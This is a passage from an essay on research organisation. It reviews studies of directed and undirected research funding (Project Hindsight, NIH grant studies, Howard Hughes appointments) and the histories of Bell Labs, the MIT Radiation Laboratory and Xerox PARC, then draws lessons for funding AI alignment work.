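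The two studies also chose technologies that favored different answers. Hindsight compared each weapon with an older one that did much the same job, so it measured what engineers needed for an upgrade. TRACES covered new products and stopped at their first appearance, so it left out most of the engineering that later improved them. Isenson conceded that the first atomic bomb would have looked different from his 20 systems, because a few great discoveries in physics made it possible.

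The upgrades also used older science, which the teams did not count. Fewer than 16 percent of the technological events drew on science from after 1935. The others applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and measurement, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Engineers had learned Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations as students and looked up other results in handbooks, some of them 15 or more years old. Isenson considered this education a major return on undirected research, but a count of recent events omits it.

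Critics also objected that Hindsight gave every event the same weight. Isenson replied that a missile's guidance computer would gain little from transistors if its other components were still large and leaky and its power came from lead batteries. This shows that a system can need many advances at once, but not that they are equally valuable, since some would have been much easier to replace than others. Still, different weights would not have helped the case for undirected research in this study. The transistor counted as directed, so giving it more weight would have made the undirected share even smaller.

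Hindsight is the better guide to where upgrades come from, such as improvements to RLHF for the next model. A way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check might be a new invention, which would make the long histories in TRACES more relevant. Those histories are also less encouraging for anyone who needs the invention within ten years.

### Following citations

Later researchers used citations instead of interviews, which let them study millions of inventions without judging each one. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research articles and counted the citation steps between each paper and the nearest patent. If a patent cites a paper, the paper is one step away. If that paper cites an older one that no patent cites, the older paper is two steps away.

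Eighty percent of papers with at least one citation connected to a later patent, and 61 percent of patents connected to an earlier paper. The connected papers and patents were typically two to four steps apart, so looking only at the papers that inventors cite directly would miss a large part of the connection.

A chain of citations is weaker evidence than an engineer's account of where an idea came from. Authors cite papers for many reasons, and in a dense network a few steps can connect works that had no real influence on each other. Patents cite earlier work mainly to establish, for legal purposes, what is new about an invention. Citations also leave out the personal contact that carried most of the design ideas in Hindsight. The 80 percent figure suggests that little cited research is completely cut off from invention, but it doesn't measure how much research proved useful.

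Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, used citations to compare basic and applied work under a single funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They followed more than 365,000 grants from 1980 to 2007. Nearly 31,000, just over 8 percent, led directly to a patent. More than 110,000, about 30 percent, produced articles that private companies later cited in their patents. Basic grants contributed to patents almost as often as applied ones.

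The Scientist's *The Invention Return on NIH Investments* reports that part of the comparison separated out grants that answered a request for applications, in which the agency names a topic. This comes close to separating problems chosen by researchers from those chosen by the agency. If researchers who choose their own topics produce patentable knowledge as often as those who follow the agency's, they must be choosing useful problems fairly often. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, that would mean α is high and direction gains little. One of the study's authors drew a similar lesson in BioWorld's *One in three NIH grants will lead to patents*, saying that "trying to prejudge relevance is really, really hard".

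There are two reasons for caution. The NIH may issue requests in neglected fields where progress is harder, which would make its direction look less effective than it is. It also has a mission to improve health, so researchers who want its money have a reason to propose relevant topics even when nobody assigns them. The result therefore supports letting researchers propose their own basic projects within a mission, but it is much weaker evidence about an institute with no practical mission.

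### What tracing leaves out

Tracing works well for finding how long research took to reach use and in which direction ideas moved. Even the two rival studies agree that undirected research tends to take decades. But a trace cannot show what would have happened without the research. If Bell's physicists had not invented the transistor, another group might have done so a year later or twenty years later, and tracing the history of the missiles that used it would not reveal which.

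To estimate the effect of funding, researchers need some areas to receive more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used differences of this kind that result from the NIH's rigid rules for ranking applications. They estimated that an extra $10 million of funding led to between two and three more private-sector patents. This is stronger evidence of the funding's effect than citation counts are.

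Tracing back from a finished product also misses the research that failed. Suppose that 90 of the 100 advances behind a technology came from directed projects and 10 from undirected ones. Directed research looks nine times as productive, but if there were 900 directed projects and 100 undirected ones in total, both kinds succeeded equally often.

Isenson ran into this problem when he compared his results with the department's budget. The department spent about a third as much on research as on exploratory development, yet scientific events were only a tenth as common as technological ones. He inferred that much of the money labeled as research had paid for technology. But the science could also have failed more often or needed more time, and a list of successes is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

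The same limitation applies to Project Hindsight's evidence on choosing between separate institutions and hybrids. Isenson compared each type of organization's share of events with its share of funds and found no clear difference between industry, the department's own laboratories and research centers attached to universities. Ordinary university departments seemed to do worse. Three-quarters of the events credited to universities came from the attached centers, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, or from other mission-oriented programs, although the centers received less than a quarter of the universities' research money.

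He also found that weapons entered engineering development with about three times as many unsolved problems when nobody had planned the earlier research around a future system. Both findings favor bringing science and engineering together under a practical goal. But the attached centers worked on problems closer to weapons than university departments did, and the study counted only results that were used in weapons. Nobody had given the departments and the centers similar problems to see which would solve more.

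## Comparisons of funding rules and their results

Economists have made fairer comparisons by studying similar scientists, or similar fields, under different rules. Most of these studies concern American biomedicine, where public records link grants to papers and papers to patents. The studies test individual rules that either arrangement could adopt, such as how long funding lasts, who picks the topic and who may use the results. None of them randomly assigned researchers to separate institutions or to hybrids.

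### Long appointments that forgive early failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder of biomedical research, appoints scientists instead of paying for projects. Candidates submit their record and a broad summary of their plans, and they can change direction once funded. According to the blog Nintil, the institute renews more than 80 percent of appointments, so support lasts a median of 16 years. Scientists who lose an appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other support. The NIH mostly pays for defined projects and is less forgiving about renewals.

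*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) uses the difference between Howard Hughes and NIH funding rules to test Manso's theory that people explore more when early failure does them little harm. It compares 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes.

The prizewinners had weaker records on average, so a simple comparison would have been unfair. Azoulay and colleagues used each scientist's record to estimate how likely the institute was to appoint them, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any constant difference between the groups.

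By this method, a Howard Hughes appointment led to 39 percent more papers and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. It also led to 35 percent more "flops", papers cited less often than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. The investigators' papers used more novel keywords, and a wider range of journals cited them.

Azoulay and colleagues took the flops as a sign that the investigators were taking bigger risks and were not just rising stars. But total output rose by 39 percent, and the number of flops rose no faster than that. The new keywords are better evidence of exploration.

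The main threat to the result is that the institute is good at choosing people. Its judges look for a major discovery made without a mentor, and they interview candidates in the later stages. The weighting works only if publication records and similar data capture everything that matters in the choice. If the institute chose one of two scientists with equally good records, that one may have had better prospects anyway. Weighting may also add to the problem, because it gives more weight to prizewinners with exceptional early records. Some of those records were partly luck, so these scientists' later work would tend to fall back towards the average under any funder.

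Nintil compared the groups without the weighting. Before their appointments, Howard Hughes investigators had 2.28 times as many top papers as the prizewinners. By the end of their careers they had 2.65 times as many, so the ratio grew by only 16 percent. This is not directly comparable with the 96 percent estimate, because career totals include the early papers, but it suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the weighting.

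Even if the whole effect is real, the funder's patience may not be the cause. An appointment brings about $1 million a year, and investigators can also apply for NIH grants. They must spend three-quarters of their time on research. The prestige may attract citations and good students, and contact with other investigators may help. The difference in funding length may also be smaller than it seems. Azoulay and colleagues described the typical NIH project grant as lasting three years, but Nintil found that fewer than a tenth were that short.

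The study is therefore decent evidence for the whole package, at least for scientists who are already outstanding, but weak evidence for any one part of it. Both groups were academic scientists, so it compares contracts rather than kinds of institution.

### Separating time, money and choice of person

The effects of grant length and grant size are easier to separate with hypothetical grants than with real ones. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at 150 American universities how they would change their research if they suddenly received a grant of up to $2 million for up to ten years. They varied the amount and length at random.

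Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants encouraged professors to expand their existing projects, while smaller ones encouraged them to try less familiar work. Neither length nor size affected how much they would work on accuracy. All the effects were small. A change of 15 to 30 percent in the size or length of a grant changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year.

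These were predictions about hypothetical grants, and people may behave differently with real ones. The results are still compatible with a large Howard Hughes effect, because a million dollars a year with a good chance of renewal is far outside the range that Myers and Tham tested. It is more like a new job than a longer grant. A funder that only extends its grants from three years to four should not expect a similar effect. Myers and Tham concluded that grant design matters more for who applies than for what the winners do.

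Stable funding also helps keep a team together. The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes a study of NIH laboratories whose funding was interrupted. In laboratories with a single major grant, more of the staff left universities, and their earnings fell by 20 percent relative to those of staff in similar laboratories with continuous funding. Employment did not change in laboratories with several grants. A second source of money may protect a team as well as a longer grant would.

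The Howard Hughes study is often used as an argument for funding people instead of projects. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) gives a reason to consider the proposals as well. Among more than 130,000 NIH project grants, those with better review scores produced better results, even among investigators with similar publication records, earlier grants and institutions. Reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' records, although they may also have known things about the applicants that were not in the data.

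### Public money and private patents

Azoulay and colleagues' study of the NIH's ranking rules concerns technology transfer. It relies on the role of luck in which applications get funded.

At the NIH, a committee for each scientific field ranks grant applications. Each NIH institute, most of which cover a disease or part of the body, then has to fund its applications in order of rank until its money runs out. Near the cutoff, luck largely determines who gets a grant. Suppose that ten applications on cell signaling in cancer fall close to the cutoff. About five should succeed, so if seven do, that area has received a windfall of two grants, or about $3.2 million at the average grant size. Azoulay and colleagues calculated these windfalls for about 14,000 combinations of disease, scientific field and year, then counted the later patents in related areas.

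The study's preferred estimate is 2.7 extra private-sector patents per $10 million. The windfalls look close to random, since they did not predict an area's funding in earlier or later years. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from about zero to just over five. A comparison using all changes in funding, rather than only windfalls, gave a more precise estimate of 3.6, but that comparison is more easily biased.

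The count includes patents that do not cite NIH research, so it would have shown if public money had merely replaced private work, and it showed no such effect. However, most of these patents are far from becoming treatments. The same method gives an estimate of roughly $130 million in NIH spending for each additional patent on a drug in late-stage trials or on the market.

Of the extra patents per $10 million, 2.2 were mainly for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, and 1.4 were for the intended disease. For instance, the cancer institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that also helps people working on tissue regeneration. The exact split is uncertain because linked patents drew on research from seven institutes on average, and the study assigned each patent to just one. Still, a funder that counted only patents for its own disease would miss a large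 part of the benefit. A hybrid with a narrow mission could make this mistake when deciding which basic research to keep.

Patents held by the grant recipients accounted for only a small fraction of the effect that Azoulay and colleagues found. Companies mostly benefited from research done elsewhere, much of which they could read in journals. The split arrangement can therefore transfer a good deal of knowledge when results are public and companies employ people who understand them. Biomedicine is a favorable case because drug companies have large research staffs and patents let them profit from what they learn.

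Applied research also spreads in this way. The Department of Energy gives grants to small companies, usually for inventions it has requested. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan studied these grants by comparing technologies that received different amounts of extra money because some states add to federal grants. Myers (2023) reports in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lectures, that the recipients produced only 26 percent of the resulting patents, and that only 37 percent of the patents were in technologies close to the requested topic. The method assumes that states did not introduce these bonuses just as their local industries were starting to grow quickly. If that is right, the economic case for subsidies covers applied research too.

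### Opening Bell's patents

A 1956 court settlement provided a natural test of what happens when a company with a great research laboratory has to share its results. The American government had accused the Bell telephone company of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market. To settle the case, Bell had to license all its existing patents for free, including those unrelated to telephones.

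*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents from other owners. The 2017 version estimated that free licensing increased the inventions that built on Bell's patents by 17 percent, mostly through young and small companies. The published version found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

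The comparison depends on finding patents that would have followed the same path as Bell's without the settlement. This is hard because Bell had recently invented the transistor, so interest in its work might have grown faster than interest in other companies' patents anyway. Free licenses could also have made inventors more willing to cite Bell, which would make its influence look larger. Neither problem obviously explains why the increase did not extend to the telephone business, where Bell was still dominant. A likely explanation is that newcomers could use Bell's ideas but had few customers for telephone equipment other than Bell.

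The settlement is therefore evidence for sharing a hybrid's results, but not for breaking up the hybrid, since Bell kept its laboratory. The order covered existing patents, so the increase in outside invention does not show how a permanent duty to share would affect a company's willingness to pay for new research.

### The cost of changing topic

A funder can also try to influence which problems scientists choose by offering money for work on a particular topic. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how scientists responded when the NIH did this. He compared the topics of the NIH's calls for applications with each scientist's earlier work, then looked at who applied.

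Scientists mostly applied for funding on topics they already worked on. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), having work in the top 1 percent for similarity to a funding call had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as having work at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer mattered much less. An earlier draft of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a fairly small change of topic required a fourfold increase in funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

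Myers's estimates suggest that something like *z*, the extra pay scientists require to give up control over their research in the model of Aghion and colleagues, can be very large. But much of it may be the cost of learning new methods and equipping a new laboratory rather than scientists' preference for their own topics. The estimates also depend on which topics the NIH chooses. If the agency issues calls in fields that scientists avoid because progress there is difficult, the cost of changing topic will look higher than it is.

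Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the high cost of targeted funding. In the 2018 draft, he judged that directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits at current levels of funding. A sensible agency would reach roughly that balance, because it would keep moving money to whichever kind was doing better. The finding applies to small changes in the NIH's existing mix, and a field with only one kind of research might gain much more from adding the other.

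### Using these results in alignment

Alignment funders can copy the Howard Hughes package under either arrangement, but its parts belong together. If Myers and Tham are right about tenure, a long grant may do little to encourage risk-taking by someone without a secure job. Committing to one project for years would also be dangerous in a field that changes this quickly. A seven-year grant ending in 2026 would have begun before any company had released a chatbot trained with RLHF. An institute or an AI company would do better to promise a researcher several years of salary and computing power, and let them drop any plan that new models had made pointless.

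The institute's reviews also suggest a way to evaluate researchers whose results will take years. Azoulay and colleagues reported that investigators found the first review lenient. Reviewers mainly looked at whether investigators had started new projects with uncertain payoffs, and performance mattered much more in the second review. An alignment team could also make its first review lenient and its second stricter, but the second would need a better measure than citation counts, which are a poor guide to how much harm the research prevented.

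Funding people rather than projects is harder in a young field. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks scientists who have already made a major discovery, and few newcomers to alignment have a record like that. For them, the proposal may be the most useful evidence a funder has. A funder could begin with project grants, then offer long appointments to researchers who do well.

Recruiting people whose skills already suit a problem is probably an easier way to influence what gets studied than persuading researchers to change topic. A statistician can move into singular learning theory and still use most of what she knows, but a specialist in the theory of agents who joins a team that tests coding assistants has to learn a different trade. The advice in *Math for AI safety* to start with a problem from a familiar branch of mathematics makes sense for this reason. Hybrids should be careful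 about reassigning theorists whenever a product has a defect, because the theorists would have to learn a new topic each time.

The case for open results is the strongest of these because it rests on two quite different studies, with large numbers of inventions. But publishing results helps only people who can use them. Academics without access to frontier models may be in much the same position as Bell's would-be competitors, who could use its patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to.

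Openness also carries a risk that these studies do not measure. Economists count it as a benefit when cancer research leads to a treatment for another disease, but a side effect of alignment research may be a more capable model, which not everyone would welcome. Some results may be worth delaying or sharing only with a restricted audience, and an organization that does this needs someone outside its sales department to decide which ones.

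Funders could replace some of this guesswork with experiments. The Institute for Progress notes that the United Kingdom set up a Metascience Unit in 2024 to test, among other things, different ways of funding science. An alignment funder could start by holding a lottery among the applications close to its cutoff. This would sacrifice little, since Azoulay and colleagues found no significant relationship between rank and later results for NIH applications in that range. The funder could give some winners a standard project grant and others a long appointment, or place some in an institute and others beside a company's engineers, and compare their work five years later.

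## Laboratories that combined research and engineering

The best evidence on how hybrids work from day to day comes from the histories of individual laboratories. Writers on the subject most often discuss Bell Telephone Laboratories, the MIT Radiation Laboratory and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Their fame makes them a poor guide to how often hybrids succeed, but good records survive of how they chose problems and how their results came into use.

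### Bell Labs

AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, set up Bell Labs in 1925 and owned it jointly with Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. When Nelson (1962) studied the laboratory for *The Link Between Science and Invention*, it employed about 11,000 people, a third of them scientists and engineers. About 15 percent of these professionals, some 500 people, did research, and the rest developed specific devices and systems. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, later estimated that research took about 10 percent of the laboratory's resources.

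Mervin Kelly, a physicist who became director of research in 1936 and president in 1951, did the most to shape this arrangement. In *Mervin Joe Kelly*, his colleague John Pierce (1975) describes how Kelly divided the technical work. Research and the earliest stage of development had no schedule. Systems engineers, about a tenth of the technical staff, decided which new systems were worth building and set the objectives for each. Everyone else developed those systems to a fixed program.

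Kelly insisted that basic research have its own unit, shared at most with closely related applied research, because he thought scientists who followed their ideas even into early development would lose touch with their fields. He also believed military projects lost time when they mixed research with the development of a particular weapon. For the Nike antiaircraft missile, a preliminary study found that engineers already had the knowledge they needed except in one area of radar, and researchers filled that gap before the project began.

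At Bell Labs, the most famous hybrid, Kelly gave researchers their own managers and budget to protect slow work from urgent work, but kept them in the same organization as the engineers. The lab was therefore divided internally along much the same line that Bush drew between universities and industry.

### How the telephone network supplied problems

At Bell Labs, systems engineers connected research and engineering. Eric Gilliam, in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, describes them as people who followed the research and also knew which parts of the network wore out, what repairs cost and how the factories made components. He gives cable sheathing as an example of the problems they were there to find. A chemist outside the company would have seen it only as a maintenance expense. According to one Bell executive, a new plastic sheath saved the company more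 than the laboratory's whole research budget for the decade in which chemists developed it.

Bell's systems engineers did the same job on a larger scale for mobile telephones. In 1947 two Bell engineers proposed covering a region with hexagonal cells, each with its own small antennas, so that distant cells could reuse the same scarce radio frequencies. Little happened until 1966, when regulators seemed likely to release more frequencies. Two systems engineers, later joined by a third, then worked out how large the cells should be, how to split them as customers multiplied, and how to pass a call from one cell to the next. Development engineers drove thousands of miles in vans full of recording equipment to measure how signals behaved. Bell began testing a system in Chicago in the late 1970s. The systems engineers' contribution included recognizing early that the project needed hundreds of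 engineering improvements but no major scientific discovery.

Researchers also helped the applied staff less formally. Gilliam reports that they could not refuse the staff's requests for help, and that these consultations gave them ideas for new research. Kelly also placed laboratories for the final stage of development at Western Electric's factories.

Researchers usually chose their own projects, but the company had already narrowed the choice by deciding whom to hire. Nelson found no geneticists at Bell Labs and few organic chemists, while the number of solid-state physicists grew as their field became more promising for communications. A scientist who drifted into an irrelevant subject could continue for a while, but managers would eventually ask him to return to relevant work or leave. In 1932 Karl Jansky discovered radio waves from interstellar space while looking for the sources of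 static on transatlantic radio calls. The discovery began radio astronomy, but according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, his managers barred him from pursuing it.

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, this amounts to raising α, the chance that a free researcher will choose the useful project, so that managers seldom need to direct anyone. Bell's needs were broad enough for this to work. Nelson thought that a company with few products would have little reason to expect good science to be useful to it.

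Freedom without guidance was less helpful. When Pierce joined in 1936, his managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and left him alone, which he later called "close to cruel and unusual punishment". He worked out what to research by talking to colleagues who needed better tubes.

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, did his greatest work while surrounded by practical problems. Before his famous paper of 1948, he worked on wartime cryptography and fire control and often advised engineers. Jeff Tsao (2025), in *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future*, credits the work on cryptography and noisy communications with inspiring the theory. Shannon is often cited as proof that Bell Labs succeeded by leaving geniuses alone, with stories of him riding a unicycle down the corridors and building chess machines. Gilliam points out that most of these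 stories date from after the 1948 paper, when managers rewarded him with unusual freedom and he achieved much less. His later output might have fallen under any arrangement, since few people have two ideas that important.

### From semiconductors to the transistor

In the 1930s Kelly hoped to replace the mechanical switches in telephone exchanges with devices that had no moving parts. Semiconductors, materials that conduct electricity less well than metals, looked promising because some of them let current through more easily in one direction than the other. Bell already made semiconductor devices, but it relied on recipes rather than an understanding of the materials. For some devices it used copper from one particular mine, which worked best for reasons nobody knew.

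Kelly responded by hiring physicists who understood the new quantum theory of solids. Recruiting was easier because the Depression had left universities and most companies with little money for scientists. The basic theory came from outside Bell, in a model that the British physicist Alan Wilson had published in 1931. It contained most of what the transistor's inventors would need, although almost everyone missed some of its implications. The materials came from wartime work on radar, which needed detectors for very short radio waves. To make them, researchers at Bell and Purdue University learned to purify silicon and germanium and to add exact amounts of other elements.

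In 1945 Kelly brought the laboratory's solid-state scientists together in one group, led by the physicist William Shockley and the chemist Stanley Morgan. The group cost about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists. Shockley wanted to build an amplifier, but Nelson found that the aim stated in the early project reports was a better understanding of semiconductors. The reports listed several devices that might result, but did not mention an amplifier.

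Shockley's first design was meant to amplify a signal by using an electric field to change the number of mobile electrons in a semiconductor, but the effect was about a thousandth of what he had calculated. John Bardeen, a theorist in the group, suggested that electrons were getting trapped at the surface. He and the experimenter Walter Brattain tested this idea. In late 1947 they found that a germanium crystal with two closely spaced contacts could amplify a current through a mechanism they had not been looking for.

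To explain the result, the group had to consider the rarer of the two kinds of charge in a semiconductor. These are negative charges and "holes", which behave like positive ones, and physicists had concentrated on whichever kind was more common in a given crystal. Once Shockley saw that the rarer kind could carry the current, he designed a better transistor on paper before anyone had built it. Project Hindsight counted Bell's work on the transistor as directed research, although nobody had planned the decisive experiment to produce the result it did.

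Bell still had to turn the device into a reliable product. An early transistor's performance could change when someone slammed a door. Kelly set up a separate group to develop it so that Shockley could stay in research. Metallurgists learned to grow purer and more regular crystals. Bell spent more on solving these problems than on the original research. In 1955 the chemist Morris Tanenbaum made a transistor from silicon, which was easier to obtain than germanium and tolerated heat better. He wrote in his notebook that it should be "a cinch to make". Gertner (2026), in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, thinks this connection to factories and a working network was probably the laboratory's most important advantage.

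### Who paid for Bell Labs

Factories and local telephone companies paid for most of the development work, while research had its own source of money. OTA's figures for 1982 show how this worked:

| Source of money | Share of budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Western Electric | 54% | Design and development of specific products |
| Western Electric | 3% | Products under government contract |
| Local telephone companies | 11% | Computer information systems |
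| AT&T headquarters | 32% | Research and systems engineering |

Most of the money from headquarters came from a levy of up to 2.5 percent on the revenue of AT&T's local telephone companies. These companies could not withdraw from the arrangement and had little control over how the laboratory spent the money. In effect, telephone customers paid a small research tax. The researchers' funding did not depend on the sales of any product, and AT&T could wait for results because it expected to be running the network decades later.

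Even so, funding was not automatic. Pierce reports that Kelly twice offered to resign because he thought AT&T was underfunding important work, and got the funds both times. Patience did not guarantee good judgment either. Gertner notes that Bell's managers saw no value in the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, and that the Picturephone of the 1960s was too expensive and clumsy to succeed.

### The Radiation Laboratory

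MIT opened its Radiation Laboratory in late 1940 to develop radar that used much shorter radio waves than existing sets. British scientists had just brought over the cavity magnetron, a device that could produce such waves at high power. With shorter waves, a radar could fit in an aircraft and still locate its target precisely. The laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people and designed more than 100 radar systems before it closed at the end of the war.

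In *Trading Zone*, the historian Peter Galison used such laboratories to argue that science gets its strength from having many different cultures of work. A trading zone is a setting where groups with different standards and aims cooperate on something without first agreeing on what it means. Galison took the idea from anthropologists who studied trade between peoples with different languages and beliefs. Such traders often develop a pidgin, a simplified language good enough for the exchange.

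At the Radiation Laboratory, radio engineers needed physicists because ordinary components no longer worked. As Galison explains, wires, capacitors and resistors were about as long as the new radar waves, so they acted as antennae. Engineers had to guide the waves through hollow metal pipes and boxes instead. Physicists could use Maxwell's equations to calculate the electric and magnetic fields inside these shapes, but a full description of the fields was of little use to someone who had to connect 20 components into a working set.

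The engineers were used to treating a component as a black box, considering only what output a given signal produced. According to notes on a talk by Galison in Joho the Blog's *Berkman Lunch* (2007), they taught the physicists to treat the problem the same way. The physicists then used field theory to calculate a few numbers for each piece of pipe, and the engineers combined those numbers using their existing rules for circuits. Because both groups accepted the same numbers, physicists could still regard the field as the real explanation while engineers cared only about the output. By the end of the war, their shared methods had become a separate discipline, microwave physics.

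This offers a more realistic aim for a hybrid than getting theorists and engineers to think alike. In alignment, a safety case could serve as the shared object if theorists could supply quantities that engineers could measure. Radar researchers had a great advantage because everyone could see whether a set had detected an aircraft.

The laboratory relied almost entirely on basic physics that scientists already knew in 1940. Maxwell's equations were about 75 years old, and researchers at Bell and MIT had studied hollow pipes as wave guides in the 1930s. Bell's George Southworth had shown before the war that old-fashioned radio crystals detected short waves better than vacuum tubes did. The magnetron was new, but British university physicists had built it under a military contract.

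The wartime work did add to basic science. It prepared the materials for the transistor and gave physicists new instruments and techniques. Edward Purcell, who had led a group at the laboratory, used these to detect nuclear magnetic resonance in 1945. But the laboratory is strong evidence only that a hybrid with an urgent goal can quickly apply existing science. Proposing a similar crash program for alignment means assuming that most of the necessary theory already exists, which many agent foundations researchers would deny.

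### Xerox PARC

Xerox opened PARC in California in 1970 and funded it with profits from the copiers it made on the other side of the country. PARC's great commercial success was the laser printer. Gary Starkweather had started developing one at a Xerox laboratory in New York State, where his managers discouraged him. He moved to PARC in 1971 and built a working printer from a modified Xerox copier. Xerox began selling a version in 1977, and laser printing became a business worth billions of dollars.

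PARC's computers earned Xerox far less. By 1973 its researchers had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, and they soon connected Altos through Ethernet, a network they also invented. Xerox never sold the Alto as an ordinary product. Its successor, the Star, went on sale in 1981 at more than $16,000 per workstation and found few buyers. Other companies did better with the ideas. Apple staff visited PARC in 1979 and later built the Macintosh. Former PARC researchers founded 3Com, which sold Ethernet equipment, and Adobe, which sold software for printing and publishing.

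Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander blamed Xerox's managers in *Fumbling the Future* (1988), the book that made PARC a well-known example of wasted research. Other accounts emphasize the distance between the laboratory and Xerox's product divisions. Henry Chesbrough and Richard Rosenbloom argued in *The Role of the Business Model in Capturing Value from Innovation* (2002) that Xerox judged inventions by whether they suited its existing business of placing expensive machines in offices and earning more as customers made more copies. The Alto also cost more than $10,000 to build in the 1970s, and few offices would have paid that much for one employee's machine.

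The printer and the Alto both came from PARC and had the same distant headquarters, so distance and poor management cannot fully explain their different outcomes. The printer could use an existing copier mechanism, and Xerox's factories and sales staff knew how to make and sell it. The Alto needed new customers, new software and a different way of selling. This favors Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's explanation, although a printer was also a much smaller undertaking than a new kind of computer.

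Whether PARC failed depends on whether one counts the benefit to Xerox or to the public. Xerox lost most of the profit from personal computing, but the public still got the mouse and the graphical interface from other companies. If an AI company's researchers found a better alignment method and its competitors adopted it first, the company might regret that, but the research would still have served its purpose.

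### What the three laboratories had in common

Each laboratory had money that did not depend on quick results and a working system that kept producing problems. The system was the telephone network at Bell, radar in combat at the Radiation Laboratory, and the office computers that researchers built and used at PARC. Bell and the Radiation Laboratory also had engineers close by who could turn results into equipment. PARC had such engineers for the printer but mostly lacked them for the computer, and the transfer of the computer to its parent company failed.

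These conditions were not enough by themselves. Bell Labs already had monopoly revenue, a network and factories in 1930, but according to Invention & Technology it did not yet stand out from the laboratories of General Electric, RCA and Du Pont. Gertner adds that telephone companies in other countries also had networks but did not invest in solid-state physics or information theory as Bell did. Hardly anyone writes about what those companies' laboratories failed to invent, so the histories make these conditions seem more likely to produce inventions than they were.

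A laboratory on Bell's scale was not indispensable either. Engineers at Texas Instruments and the young company Fairchild Semiconductor invented the integrated circuit in the late 1950s without one. But both companies had drawn on Bell's work. Texas Instruments used Bell's patents, and Fairchild's founders had worked for Shockley after he left Bell.

Much of the rest was particular to the time. Kelly could hire brilliant physicists in the 1930s because they had few other offers, and quantum theory had just made rapid progress possible in solid-state physics. The war attracted staff to the Radiation Laboratory and justified its expense. Kelly's judgment also mattered, and Pierce warned that Kelly's system depended on inspired leadership. Under weaker managers, he wrote, researchers could easily drift away from the organization's purpose while everyone else ignored them. Kelly also had failures.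 PBS (1999) reports that he did not step in when Bardeen became frustrated with Shockley, and Bell lost Bardeen to the University of Illinois.

An organization that wants to copy these laboratories can influence its funding, the problems it works on and its researchers' access to engineers. It has much less control over whether its science is about to advance.

### When the money goes

The American government broke up AT&T's monopoly in 1984. The local telephone companies became independent and the research levy ended. AT&T's president had promised the Senate in 1982 that the company would not skimp on basic research. In 1985 OTA reported concerns that competition would push money towards products, but it found no convincing reason to predict that AT&T would become less innovative. It also thought the company was highly unlikely to abandon research in the sciences most important to its business.

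The research organization changed little for a few years. In 1990 Arno Penzias, the Nobel laureate who ran it, reorganized it around the company's more immediate needs, and another reorganization followed in 1995. From the early 1990s, according to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*, about half the researchers worked on joint projects with business units, with milestones and timetables. That may have helped technology transfer, and OTA's prediction about innovation in general could still have been right. But Robert Dynes, a physicist who left for a university, complained that research was now judged mainly by its relevance to the company's business. AT&T's president may have been sincere in his promise to the Senate, but it did not bind the company as the levy had. Aghion and colleagues identified the same problem with any owner's promise of freedom.

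Bell Labs was an extreme case of a wider decline in corporate science. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, studied large American companies from 1980 to 2006 and found that their scientists published less over time in a range of industries. The value companies gained from doing scientific research also fell, while the value of their patents stayed about the same. Changes in publishing habits were unlikely to be the main reason for the decline, and science remained useful for invention. The companies still wanted the results of scientific research but had become less willing to fund it internally.

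An earlier version of the study by Arora and colleagues linked the decline to globalization and to companies' narrower range of businesses. The second link fits Nelson's view that basic research suits companies with many uses for unexpected results. Life-science companies, whose drug patents protect discoveries unusually well, cut their publications only slightly. These are associations, so they cannot show how much each cause contributed. The data end in 2006, and Kratsios's statement that companies' basic research now rivals that of universities suggests that spending has since recovered, at least among firms as rich as today's largest technology companies.

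A hybrid is therefore hard to sustain because, as Arrow argued about basic research, the company that funds it captures only part of the benefit. AT&T could bear the cost because its monopoly let it keep enough of that benefit. A company with strong competitors cannot count on doing so, and its best researchers may leave to start their own companies.

Tsao proposes funding hybrid laboratories without restoring monopolies. Government or philanthropy would fund about ten laboratories inside companies, each with around $100 million a year from the funder and $20 million from its host. After ten years, judges would renew only the seven or eight that had contributed most to public knowledge, regardless of their hosts' profits. The funding would replace the steady money that Bell Labs lost, and the review would give researchers a reason to publish. Each host would still have to let outsiders' priorities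 guide some of the people in its building and lend them engineers it also needed for its own products. A funder would have to settle those terms in the contract before research began.

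## Separate institutes, and programmes that join basic and applied work by contract

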